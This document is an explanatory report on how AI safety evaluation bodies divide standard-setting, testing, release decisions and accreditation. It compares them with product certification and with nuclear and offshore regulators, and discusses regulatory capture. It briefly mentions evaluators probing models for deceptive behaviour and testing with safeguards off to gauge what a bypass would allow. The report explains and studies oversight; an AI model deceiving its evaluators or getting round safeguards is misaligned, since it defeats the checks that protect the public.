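# The institutional design and incentives of AI safety evaluation bodies

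## Who sets AI safety standards, who tests against them, and who decides?

AI safety evaluation bodies are organisations that examine advanced AI models, or the companies that build them (developers), and report on the dangers they find. Some belong to governments, others are charities or private firms, and developers also have their own testing teams. The UK and the US announced the first government institutes in November 2023, and five more jurisdictions had followed by the time the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from autumn 2026, Andrew Freedman put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside checks of AI companies.

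A test result changes nothing unless someone has set out how safe a system must be and someone has the power to act when it falls short. For electrical goods, different organisations do these jobs, under arrangements that took decades to settle. Advanced AI has no arrangements as settled as these, and it is still an open question whether one body should do several of the jobs and who should pay for the work.

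### Five jobs, in one example

Suppose a government worries that an AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), people can engineer and replicate biological threats with common laboratory equipment, and one of the main barriers for novices is their lack of skill in carrying out complex procedures. A model that supplied the skill would weaken that barrier. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the model than without it, usually compared with using a search engine and textbooks.

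The first step is to write the standard, a written statement of what a system or company must do or show, and for what purpose. For example, a standard might bar developers from releasing a model that gives an untrained person substantial uplift towards a biological weapon, unless safeguards reliably block that help. Its purpose would be to keep the number of people who can make such a weapon very small. The standard-setter, the body that writes and revises the standard, must decide what "substantial" means, who counts as untrained, and whether the safeguards must hold against someone trying hard to get round them. These questions are partly technical, but how much added risk is acceptable is a value judgement that experiments can't settle.

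Next, somebody designs a test. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the test needs a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in matters a great deal. A set of exam questions is cheap and easy to repeat. Scale AI, a data company, built one for chemistry, called DualChem, with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that it has 600 questions, curated by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale kept the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

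A question set tests what a model knows and what it will tell a user, but not whether a novice could use the answers. A randomised trial comes closer to testing that, but is slow and expensive. One group of novices gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, which requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. In both kinds of test, the designer must choose whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. With safeguards off, the test measures what the model could contribute if someone bypassed them.

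The evaluator is the body that runs the test, which means getting access to the model, recruiting people, collecting results and writing a report. Suppose, as an invented example, that 9 of 20 novices complete the procedure with the model and 4 of 20 complete it without. The success rates are 45% and 20%, so the measured uplift is 25 percentage points. With groups this small, though, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 points to +53. The evaluator could truthfully report either "no statistically significant uplift" or that novices with the model succeeded more than twice as often as those without it.

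Someone then decides whether to release the model, hold it back, add safeguards, or withdraw a model already on sale. The invented result shows why this is a separate job. Its interval includes zero and reaches +53 points, so it should stop the release if the standard requires the developer to show that uplift is small, but it lets the model through if the standard requires the evaluator to show that uplift is large. Whoever assigns the burden of proof therefore makes much of the decision in advance, perhaps without noticing.

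The remaining job is checking the evaluator, which can be done by accreditation or by a back-check. Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent and impartial, based on a review of its staff, methods and conflicts of interest. A back-check is a second, independent test of something the evaluator has already tested. Accreditation should catch a laboratory that employs no biologists, but it would probably miss a competent laboratory that softened one report, which a back-check might catch.

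### The model for ordinary products

A spark from an electric motor in a refinery could ignite gas. A committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the standard for such motors. The manufacturer hires an outside certifier, which tests the motor and issues a certificate stating that it meets the standard. An accreditor examines the certifier. Buyers, insurers and governments decide how much to rely on the certificate, and in many places the law requires one before the motor can be sold.

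The rules for certifiers and accreditors are in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, which the IEC publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors. *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), from IECEx, the IEC's certification system for equipment in explosive atmospheres, sets out the requirements of 17065 clause by clause. A certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, or offer its clients consultancy. It also may not market its work as linked with a consultancy firm, or imply that using a particular firm would make certification faster or cheaper. Staff who have advised on a product must stay out of the decision on that product for a set period, often two years.

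The ban on consultancy covers only taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the thing under certification, according to *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors. A certifier may still advise the same client in fields where it does not certify, as long as it has weighed the risk to its impartiality.

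A certifier must also keep looking for relationships that could bias it. IECEx's list of these includes ownership, shared resources, finances, contracts and commissions for referring clients. If the certifier finds a risk, it must be able to show how it removes or reduces that risk. It must disclose how it is funded. It also needs a standing mechanism, typically a committee, in which no single interest dominates. If the certifier's managers ignore the committee, its members may go to the authorities or the accreditor.

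The client may pay the certifier, and the same certifier may both run the test and decide on the certificate, though people often assume otherwise. ISO/IEC 17065 requires general information about fees but does not require that the money come from anyone other than the client. Testing and deciding are separated by assigning them to different people. For example, the certification group Normec promises in its *Principles of impartiality and objectivity* that the people who make the certification decision took no part in the audit (an examination of a company's claims and practices against a standard).

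Accreditors face a stricter separation. The standard 17011 aims to make them competent, consistent and impartial, according to the American accreditor ANAB's summary, *ISO/IEC 17011*. An accreditor may not sell the testing or certification that it accredits others to do, or sell advice to the bodies it assesses. EU Regulation 765/2008 goes further by forbidding a national accreditor to compete with certifiers or own shares in one, and by allowing only one accreditor per member state, as European Accreditation explains. A certifier therefore mostly cannot choose a more lenient accreditor. Accreditors also normally distribute no profits, according to *ISO 17011* by Cyber AB, the accreditor for cybersecurity assessments of US defence contractors.

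ISO writes standards but issues no certificates. The IEC writes standards and also runs the IECEx certification system, although its member certifiers issue the certificates.

### Who does the jobs for advanced AI in December 2026

Developers do most of the standard-setting, testing and deciding. The largest ones publish safety frameworks, which name levels of dangerous capability, describe how the company will test for them and commit it to safeguards at each level. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and all three cover biological weapons. So in the running example, the developer writes the standard and can rewrite it, designs and runs the test, and decides whether to release the model. When a model comes out, the developer usually publishes a "system card", a report that includes test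 results, though NPR found that it can give little detail on how the company reached them. In September 2026, executives of six companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator as well, in a voluntary document that President Trump unveiled.

The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and biosecurity is one of the named concerns. NIST says that the centre,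 under its old name, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release, adding to its existing partnerships.

The centre also helps to write voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on how to run automated question-and-answer tests, was open for comment until March 2026. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is very close to the running example ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI). CAISSI therefore helps to write standards, design tests and run them, but has no power to stop a release.

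The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position but has more money. It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it tests leading models before and after release. Its budget is £66 million a year, by its own figures, while CAISI gets $10 million, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The institute says its early access to models supports companies' decisions about safety, but it cannot make those decisions for them. IAPS named the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and neither the UK nor the US body lists any such power in its remit today.

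The European Union has a regulator with enforcement powers. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter duties for those that pose what it calls systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees these duties. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint outside experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office also organised the drafting of a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they meet the duties. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers bring in third-party evaluators but does not require it.

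Europe also has notified bodies, which check products against EU rules before sale. A member state vets each one and reports it to the Commission. They are the closest European equivalent of the certifiers described above. Under the AI Act, they assess some "high-risk" systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI inside medical devices. They have no role in assessing general-purpose models, so no notified body would examine the model in the weapons example.

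The remaining evaluators are private. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds methods for examining AI systems. SecureBio, another nonprofit, evaluates biological capabilities, the work closest to the running example. Outside evaluators like these bring specialist knowledge and can think of tests that an in-house team might not, as NPR noted. They work by agreement with developers and cannot force them to hand over a model or act on a report.

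A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. California law has created a category called "independent verification organization" for outside bodies that the state recognises to assess AI systems.

| Body | Writes the standard | Designs the test | Runs the test | Decides what follows | Checks the evaluator |
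|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, in their own frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes, whether to release | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary guidance only | Yes, sometimes with companies | Yes, by agreement with the developer | No | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | No binding standards | Yes | Yes, by agreement with the developer | No; it informs governments and developers | No |
| AI Office and Commission (EU) | Organised the code of practice | Can do so | Can do so, or appoint experts | Yes, up to withdrawal and fines | Only in choosing its own experts |
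| Notified bodies (EU) | No | Within the rules for each product | Some high-risk systems; no general-purpose models | Grant or refuse a certificate | No |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio | Only for their own working conditions | Yes | Yes, by agreement with the developer | No | No |

The final column is nearly empty, which is the biggest difference from the refinery motor. No accreditor examines METR or SecureBio the way a national accreditor examines a product certifier, though California's scheme of state recognition comes closest. Several evaluators have partly filled the gap by adopting AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about access and conflicts of interest. The evaluators wrote this standard themselves through their trade group, the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, much as developers write the frameworks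 they follow.

The other difference is who decides. The motor's manufacturer cannot award itself the certificate. In the US and the UK, a developer can review its own uplift results, and those of any evaluator it invited, and release the model anyway. The EU gives a public body the power to decide, but that body also helps shape the code and can run the tests, so this arrangement is also far from the ISO pattern.

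### Why an evaluator's interests can differ from the public's

The public wants an accurate report in time to act on it, whether or not the news is good. The people who work for evaluators mostly want that too, but they also want to keep working, and the developer controls much of what they need to do so, including the model, the time to test it, and often the money.

In the invented trial with a 25-point uplift and a wide interval, the evaluator can truthfully summarise the result in two ways, and the developer would much prefer "no statistically significant uplift". Leading with the other summary annoys a company that can pick a different evaluator next time. If the evaluator leads with the milder one and the model later helps somebody make a weapon, the harm falls on strangers, perhaps years later, and quite possibly nobody traces it to the report's wording. The mild report may then prove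 to be a false pass, a favourable finding on a system that does not meet the purpose of the standard. Even if nobody lies, this matters if the doubtful calls lean the same way.

Evaluators have been fairly open about these pressures. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its access to companies' products without paying for all the computing power, give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it works out of a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and some of the people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio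 cut the scope of its work and went ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks companies can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power".

Accenture's case is different because it also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the adoption of Anthropic's AI tools by other firms. The companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment. ISO/IEC 17065 does not bind Accenture here because an embedded evaluator does not issue product certificates. If it did, Accenture could not distribute a product it certified, and it is unclear whether promoting a product to business customers counts as distributing it. Even if it does not, Accenture would have to identify the relationship as a risk and be able to show how it reduced that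 risk. METR's disclosures go some way towards identifying risks of this kind, but there is no accreditor to judge whether they are enough.

Evaluators also have a reason to avoid leniency, because their main asset is their credibility and one exposed false pass could ruin it. This deters false passes only to the extent that someone would discover them, and back-checks are the obvious way to do that. Evaluators can also be biased towards alarm. If their donors worry about AI, they may find it easier to raise money after a frightening result than after a dull one. This bias would not neatly cancel the bias towards leniency, since the two would affect different evaluators on different questions.

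Government institutes charge developers no fee, which removes one source of influence. But they still depend on developers for access, because their agreements with them are voluntary, and they answer to politicians. In November 2026 two former officials told AP that CAISSI staff had recently been under instructions to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry.

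When such pulls add up over time, the result is regulatory capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Capture does not require bribery, and later writers have paid more attention to subtler causes. An overseer that gets all its information from the industry comes to see the problems as the industry sees them. Staff who expect to work for a company one day may hesitate to offend it, and people who share an office and a social circle tend to share assumptions.

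The term "capture" is also used too loosely. An evaluator that agrees with a developer may simply be right, and political pressure from a government on its own institute is not capture unless the government is acting on the industry's behalf. To establish capture, a critic has to show that the overseer's conduct moved away from the standard's purpose and that the industry's influence caused the shift. Personal ties alone are weak evidence, particularly in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, and that people who have it will probably have dealt with the companies during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with such a history would remove many of the people who know how to design biological tests.

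## Should one body both write the standards and do the testing?

Rules about personal ties can only partly prevent capture in such a small field, but governments can also choose whether the same body writes standards and tests against them. Products are usually tested by organisations other than the one that wrote the standard, but this division hardly exists for advanced AI. Developers do both jobs under their own frameworks, and the US government's testing centre drafts guidance as well as running tests. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes government institutes as working out the technical details of tests, alongside NIST and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and predicts that the institutes will eventually run such tests too.

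Since the 1990s, economists have studied when a government should split an overseer in two. Several of their results favour splitting, but each holds only under particular conditions, and the results about capture concern a different split from the one between writing standards and testing.

### Who notices that the standard is wrong?

Suppose the standard in the weapons example measures uplift by giving novices written answers from the model, but does not cover models that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Even if its staff are honest, a body that wrote this standard and has passed a dozen models under it will be slow to see the gap, because people who did not think of photographs when they wrote the standard may not think of them when they design the test. It will be even slower to announce the gap, because that would mean admitting that its officials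 missed something and that some of the dozen models may have passed wrongly.

Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, retell a formal argument for a second body by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. A decision-maker choosing between two options, such as keeping a standard and tightening it, pays an investigator to look for evidence. The decision-maker cannot see how hard the investigator looks, so the reward can depend only on the decision. Evidence for one option leads to that option, while no evidence, or evidence for both, leads to no decision and a lower reward. An investigator who has found a reason to keep the standard therefore does best to stop, because also finding a reason to tighten it would reduce the reward. A different investigator assigned to look for reasons to tighten it loses nothing by finding them.

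The argument fails if the two investigators strike a deal. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, adds that rival advocates need a referee. The reward rule seems about right for an institute whose standing rises when governments and companies adopt its standard. It fits a university laboratory less well, because academics can build their reputations by publishing awkward results.

As an invented example, suppose that a standard omits a serious hazard 20% of the time. If a separate evaluator notices half of these omissions and is free to report them, the rate of unreported omissions falls to 10%. If the evaluator may report only a pass or a fail on the listed items, the rate stays at 20%, even if it notices an omission. The rate is also 20% if one body does both jobs and its testers share the writers' blind spot. Separation therefore helps catch omissions only if the evaluator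 may report hazards outside the standard.

The one-half detection rate is an assumption, and other rates can reverse the ranking. If the combined body's testers notice and report a quarter of the omissions, 15% of standards still have a gap. If the separate evaluator recruits all its staff from the standard-setter and notices only a tenth, 18% do. The result also depends on whether the standard-setter acts on the reports. If it fixes only half of the omissions that an independent evaluator reports, 15% of standards still have a gap.

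### Writing what is cheap to test

A body that must run every test it writes into a standard has a reason to choose cheap ones. For biological uplift, it would favour a question set over a randomised trial with novices. A separate standard-setter does not pay for the testing, so it can base its requirements on what matters. But it may also write requirements that nobody knows how to test, which is a risk while the methods are still new.

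*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law article about US federal agencies with several goals, gives a more general reason to worry. It draws on two ideas from economics. First, some tasks help each other while others compete, and an agency tends to neglect a competing task because effort on it makes the rest harder. Second, when an agency's political overseers base its rewards on what they can measure, the agency does more of what is measured. So an agency will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that also conflict with easily measured ones. Biber stresses that this happens even if the agency's staff want exactly what the legislature wants and no interest group has captured the agency.

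In a combined body, completed tests are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether a standard serves its purpose. If the two jobs compete for the same specialists, Biber's theory predicts that the standards will suffer. The prediction assumes, among other simplifications, a single political master who rewards measured performance. Biber concedes that governments reward agencies much more bluntly than firms reward employees, mostly through budgets, appointments and unpleasant hearings. The two jobs also may not always compete. An hour spent working out why a test gave a strange result probably improves the next draft of the standard, but an hour spent recruiting novices probably doesn't. To the extent that testing and writing standards help each other, Biber's reasoning favours keeping them together.

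Biber argues that splitting an agency is not an obvious cure, because its goals are often too entangled to separate. He also considers having another agency monitor the neglected goal. That agency could be limited to commenting, which takes few resources but is easy to ignore, or it could have the power to block decisions, which is more effective but leads to litigation and takes up politicians' time. For AI, either option would mean that one institute writes the standard and does the testing while a different body reviews whether the standard covers the right hazards.

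Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, start from reputation instead of measured rewards. Tirole (1993) gives an early version of the reasoning in *The Internal Organization of Government*. Officials earn fixed pay and work hard partly to impress whoever might promote or hire them. Observers don't know exactly how able an official is, so they judge from results. Suppose a result depends on ability multiplied by effort. If observers expect effort at a task, they take good results as a sign of ability, so the official has a reason to work at it. If they expect no effort, they learn nothing about ability from the results, and the official may as well ignore the task. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. Tirole compares this to students choosing between mathematics and Latin. If universities select on mathematics, students neglect Latin,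 and Latin grades are then a poor guide to their talent.

An official with two missions could divide effort between them, but in Tirole's version this arrangement is fragile. If one success is enough to show ability, the official does better to concentrate on one mission. When observers cannot tell which mission the official is pursuing, they give less credit for success and less blame for failure. Dewatripont and colleagues call such missions fuzzy. They conclude that multiple missions weaken incentives, that fuzziness weakens them further, and that specialising strengthens them.

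The managers of an institute that both writes standards and tests models could explain a poor year of testing by saying they had spent the year on standards, and outsiders would have no good way to check. But this concern about incentives applies only if outsiders see the results, today's results predict officials' performance in later jobs, and officials care about those jobs. Where evaluation reports stay confidential, outsiders see little however the government divides the work. The concern also depends on writing and testing being separate missions. If outsiders judged the institute only by whether dangerous models reached the public, both tasks would serve the same mission.

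### Two bodies to win over

If one body writes the standard and tests against it, a developer that wants leniency needs to influence only one organisation. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show when splitting a regulator makes capture harder. The regulators they study can discover information that a company wants to hide from the government. The company can share the gains from secrecy with a regulator who keeps quiet, through cash or a later job. To prevent this, the government must reward regulators at least as well for reporting the information as the company would for hiding it. Separation therefore helps if keeping two regulators honest costs the government less than keeping one honest.

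Two regulators can be less expensive to keep honest than one, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has two awkward facts to hide, and gains £14 million if both stay hidden but only £4 million if one does. A single regulator who has found both can demand a bribe of up to £14 million, which the government has to match. Suppose instead that two regulators look for one fact each, and neither knows what the other has found. One regulator's silence is worth £4 million to the company if the other reports, and £10 million if the other has found nothing. The company would pay a £4 million bribe in either case, so the government can keep both regulators honest for £8 million. However, a regulator who puts the chance that the other has found nothing above 40% does better by demanding £10 million, and the advantage of splitting the work shrinks as that chance rises. Laffont and Martimort's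 result has a similar condition. It holds when regulators make offers that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

Writing with Aubert a year later, Laffont acknowledged that such arguments rely on the separated regulators not colluding, and that if they colluded perfectly, they would act as a single regulator. A government can make collusion harder by giving the two regulators different information, but this reduces the value of separating them. Aubert and Laffont also warn against letting two bodies supervise each other, because each can then easily repay leniency with leniency. AI evaluators are a small community and wrote their own minimum operating conditions through a shared trade group, so it would be rash to assume that they never coordinate.

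The result is also hard to apply to AI standards because Laffont and Martimort divide up the monitoring, so that each regulator holds private information about the company. A standard-setter that works from published research may hold none. A developer can still lobby it for a looser standard, but that is a different problem from paying a regulator to hide what it knows. The theory comes closer to supporting two evaluators for one developer, one with access to its biological test results and the other to its security records, than a separate drafting committee.

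*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) presents a model closer to safety regulation. A company can pay for precautions that make an accident less likely, but the government cannot see whether it has done so. The government can reward the company when no accident happens, and it can send inspectors before or after an accident. If the inspectors are honest, it makes no difference whether one body or two do the inspecting. If companies can bribe them, one body is cheaper to buy off than two, because the model assumes that each extra pound of a bribe is harder to hide than the last. A company therefore saves money by spreading its payments over a long relationship with a single body.

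After an accident, a separate investigator may uncover both the company's skimped precautions and its payment to the first inspector. The company can then buy the first inspector's silence only where no later investigation would expose the payment. That makes capture harder for the company and cheaper for the government to prevent. Hiriart and colleagues rule out direct deals between the two inspectors, and their result would weaken if large bribes were as easy to hide as small ones. Their example of such a split is Canada's decision to create a separate aviation safety board instead of letting the transport department investigate accidents in the industry it regulated. For AI, their reasoning supports having one body test a model before release and another investigate incidents, but it has less bearing on who should draft the standard.

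### The case for keeping the jobs together

Testers are usually the first to find out where a standard fails. In the weapons trial, the staff watching novices at the bench might see that the model helped most when something had gone wrong, a situation the standard ignores. If the same body writes the standard, it can put this into the next draft within weeks. A separate committee has to learn it from a report, if the evaluator's agreement with the developer allows one, and then find time to discuss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside examination of leading developers, claims that good auditing would help people learn from real-world outcomes and update standards. The auditors it proposes are private organisations, so they would need a way to pass those lessons to whoever writes the standards.

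Expertise is also scarce. Aubert and Laffont advise poorer countries with few trained regulators to centralise regulation at first, keep the rules simple while they build up staff, and split up some regulatory functions later as regulation grows more sophisticated. The comparison with AI is loose, but few people can design a biological uplift trial, and each one who moves to a standards body is lost to testing. But Aubert and Laffont argue that many conditions in poorer countries make separation more valuable as a defence against capture, while also making genuine separation harder to enforce. AI testing, a young field with little outside scrutiny, may have the same problem.

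People can also specialise without working for different organisations. When the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, its duties overlapped with those of the Department of Justice, which was publicly said to have too much work. Aubert and Laffont point out that a specialised bureau inside the department would have solved that problem, and suspect that Congress wanted more control over how officials enforced competition law. Arguments for a separate AI standards body based on workload or expertise are open to the same objection, since a specialised unit within a single body could meet either need.

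Separating the two roles also makes it easier to shift blame after an accident. The evaluator can say that it tested everything the standard required, and the standard-setter can say that the test was poor. Tirole warns about the many institutions now taking on climate policy: "All being accountable may mean that no-one is." A single body that wrote the standard and ran the test has nobody else to blame for either, although it may find it easier to hide that anything went wrong. With two bodies, the developer may also have to negotiate access and confidentiality twice.

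A more practical objection to separating the two roles is that, in late 2026, the second body may barely exist. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the standards organisations, accreditation hubs and adjudication bodies around AI evaluation as nascent, and argues that this exposes evaluation to both industry and ideological capture. If a government barred its institute from writing standards today, evaluators would have little to test against except the developers' own frameworks, and the industry would in effect set the standards.

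### Staff, budget, leadership and legal mandate

Standard-writing and testing can be separated by staff, budget or leadership, without separating all three. With separate staff, different people write the standard and run the tests, much as a product certifier keeps its auditors out of the certification decision. This costs little and brings a fresh perspective, but both teams still answer to a director who can withhold an embarrassing finding. Separate budgets stop the director from cutting the testers' money after a bad result, or from choosing a weaker test to pay for more drafting. With separate leadership, the head of testing can publicly contradict the head of standards, provided that neither can dismiss the other. If both report to the same minister, the minister can still silence either.

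A separate legal mandate gives each body duties and powers that its managers cannot bargain away. It can settle whether testers may look beyond the standard and whether they may publish without permission. In the blind-spot example, the result depends almost entirely on these permissions. If contracts confine several independent firms to the checklist, the omissions stay at 20%. A team inside a combined institute could reduce them if the law protected its right to report what the standard leaves out. For AI, protecting that right looks more urgent than creating separate organisations, because expertise is scarce and outside standard-setters are weak. The case for a wholly separate organisation is stronger when investigating incidents, since the original testers would be examining their own mistakes.

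The mandate also determines whether a second body can block a release or only comment on it. Aubert and Laffont use a simple calculation, based on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, to compare ways of combining two fallible decision-makers. Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of dangerous models and blocks 20% of safe ones, with independent errors. If a release needs both approvals, 4% of dangerous models and 64% of safe ones get through. If either approval is enough, the figures are 36% and 96%. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, as here, requiring both approvals is better if the total harm expected from dangerous models exceeds the total benefit expected from safe ones. But if the two bodies had the same blind spot, they would pass the same dangerous models, and the 4% would rise towards 20%.

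Information is harder to divide than any of these. Laffont and Martimort's gain depends on neither regulator knowing what the other has found, while the case for combining the jobs depends on testers telling the drafters what they have learned. An evaluator could ease the conflict by telling the standard-setter that the standard ignores photographs, without revealing how a particular developer's model performed. But a careful standard-setter would want to see the evidence before changing the standard, and the developer's confidentiality terms may well cover that evidence.

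## What happened when other regulators split or joined their functions?

Economic models can show how a combined regulator might go wrong, but governments have also split such regulators in practice, usually soon after a disaster. Four cases come up often. The US broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In the fourth case, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

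The four cases, often cited as proof that a regulator should have only one job, concern different jobs. The two nuclear regulators shared an organisation with people who promoted nuclear power. The offshore regulator also leased out the seabed and collected revenue from drilling. Boeing was helping to test its own product. None of the reforms separated writing rules from testing against them, which is the split at issue for an AI institute that does both.

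### Promoting an industry and regulating it

The Atomic Energy Commission developed reactors and produced material for nuclear weapons, but it also licensed private nuclear plants and was responsible for their safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety programme was too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. Congress acted on these complaints without waiting for a major accident.

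The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and weapons work to an Energy Research and Development Administration. Both new bodies opened in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy. The Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

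The old commission's regulators already had their own division. The U.S. Senate's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a committee report on the bill, compared that division's staffing and funding with those of the planned new body. So the Act mainly added separate leaders and a separate legal mandate. Five commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Act lets a president dismiss a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection works only if presidents respect it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had given no cause.

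Congress also worried that the new regulator would lack expertise. The Act requires other federal agencies to do research for the NRC, at the NRC's expense, and to let it use their facilities to build its own knowledge. The NRC also licenses some of the government's own demonstration reactors, so its oversight extends to projects of the agency that promotes nuclear power.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which by then had spent four years under separate leadership. The attitude probably persisted because the Act had moved the licensing staff across along with their work. The split may still have helped, but nobody knows how the Atomic Energy Commission would have done had it stayed whole.

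Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, the utility that ran the plant, amounted to regulatory capture, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

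According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, NISA's officials had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe, so they were reluctant to write new safety rules. TEPCO resisted such rules because they could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The commission thought NISA's place inside the ministry made this worse.

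It is hard to say how much the regulator's place inside the industry ministry contributed to the Fukushima accident. The investigating commission traced the accident to "organisational and regulatory systems" rather than any one person's competence, in a passage quoted by Rappler. But World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* describes the same report as blaming Japanese culture rather than any single organisation. If the culture was at fault, moving the regulator to another ministry would help less. Japan also already had a second safety body outside the industry ministry, an advisory commission in the Cabinet Office, and it did not prevent the accident.

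In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. Two years later the authority absorbed a separate organisation that had carried out inspections and technical analysis for NISA. So Japan separated regulation from promotion while bringing rule-writing and testing closer together to give the new regulator more expertise.

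The authority set stricter standards in 2013 and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. NISA had no comparable record of refusing, but the accident had also changed what the Japanese public would accept, so the new structure doesn't fully explain the difference.

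The US government's AI testing centre has something in common with NISA, because its parent, the Commerce Department, exists largely to help American business. The centre does not grant licences, so any pull towards the industry would show up in which models it tests and how it words its findings.

### Collecting revenue and inspecting rigs

The US has tried three arrangements for managing offshore oil, as the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time*. Before 1982, one bureau of the Interior Department sold the drilling leases, and another, the US Geological Survey, supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. The Geological Survey was an agency of scientists and collected royalties poorly. An independent panel accused it of losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a congressional committee blamed the divided structure for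 "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

Interior Secretary James Watt put offshore leasing, offshore safety and royalty collection into one new agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Congress and its auditors broadly approved, and some wanted to merge more.

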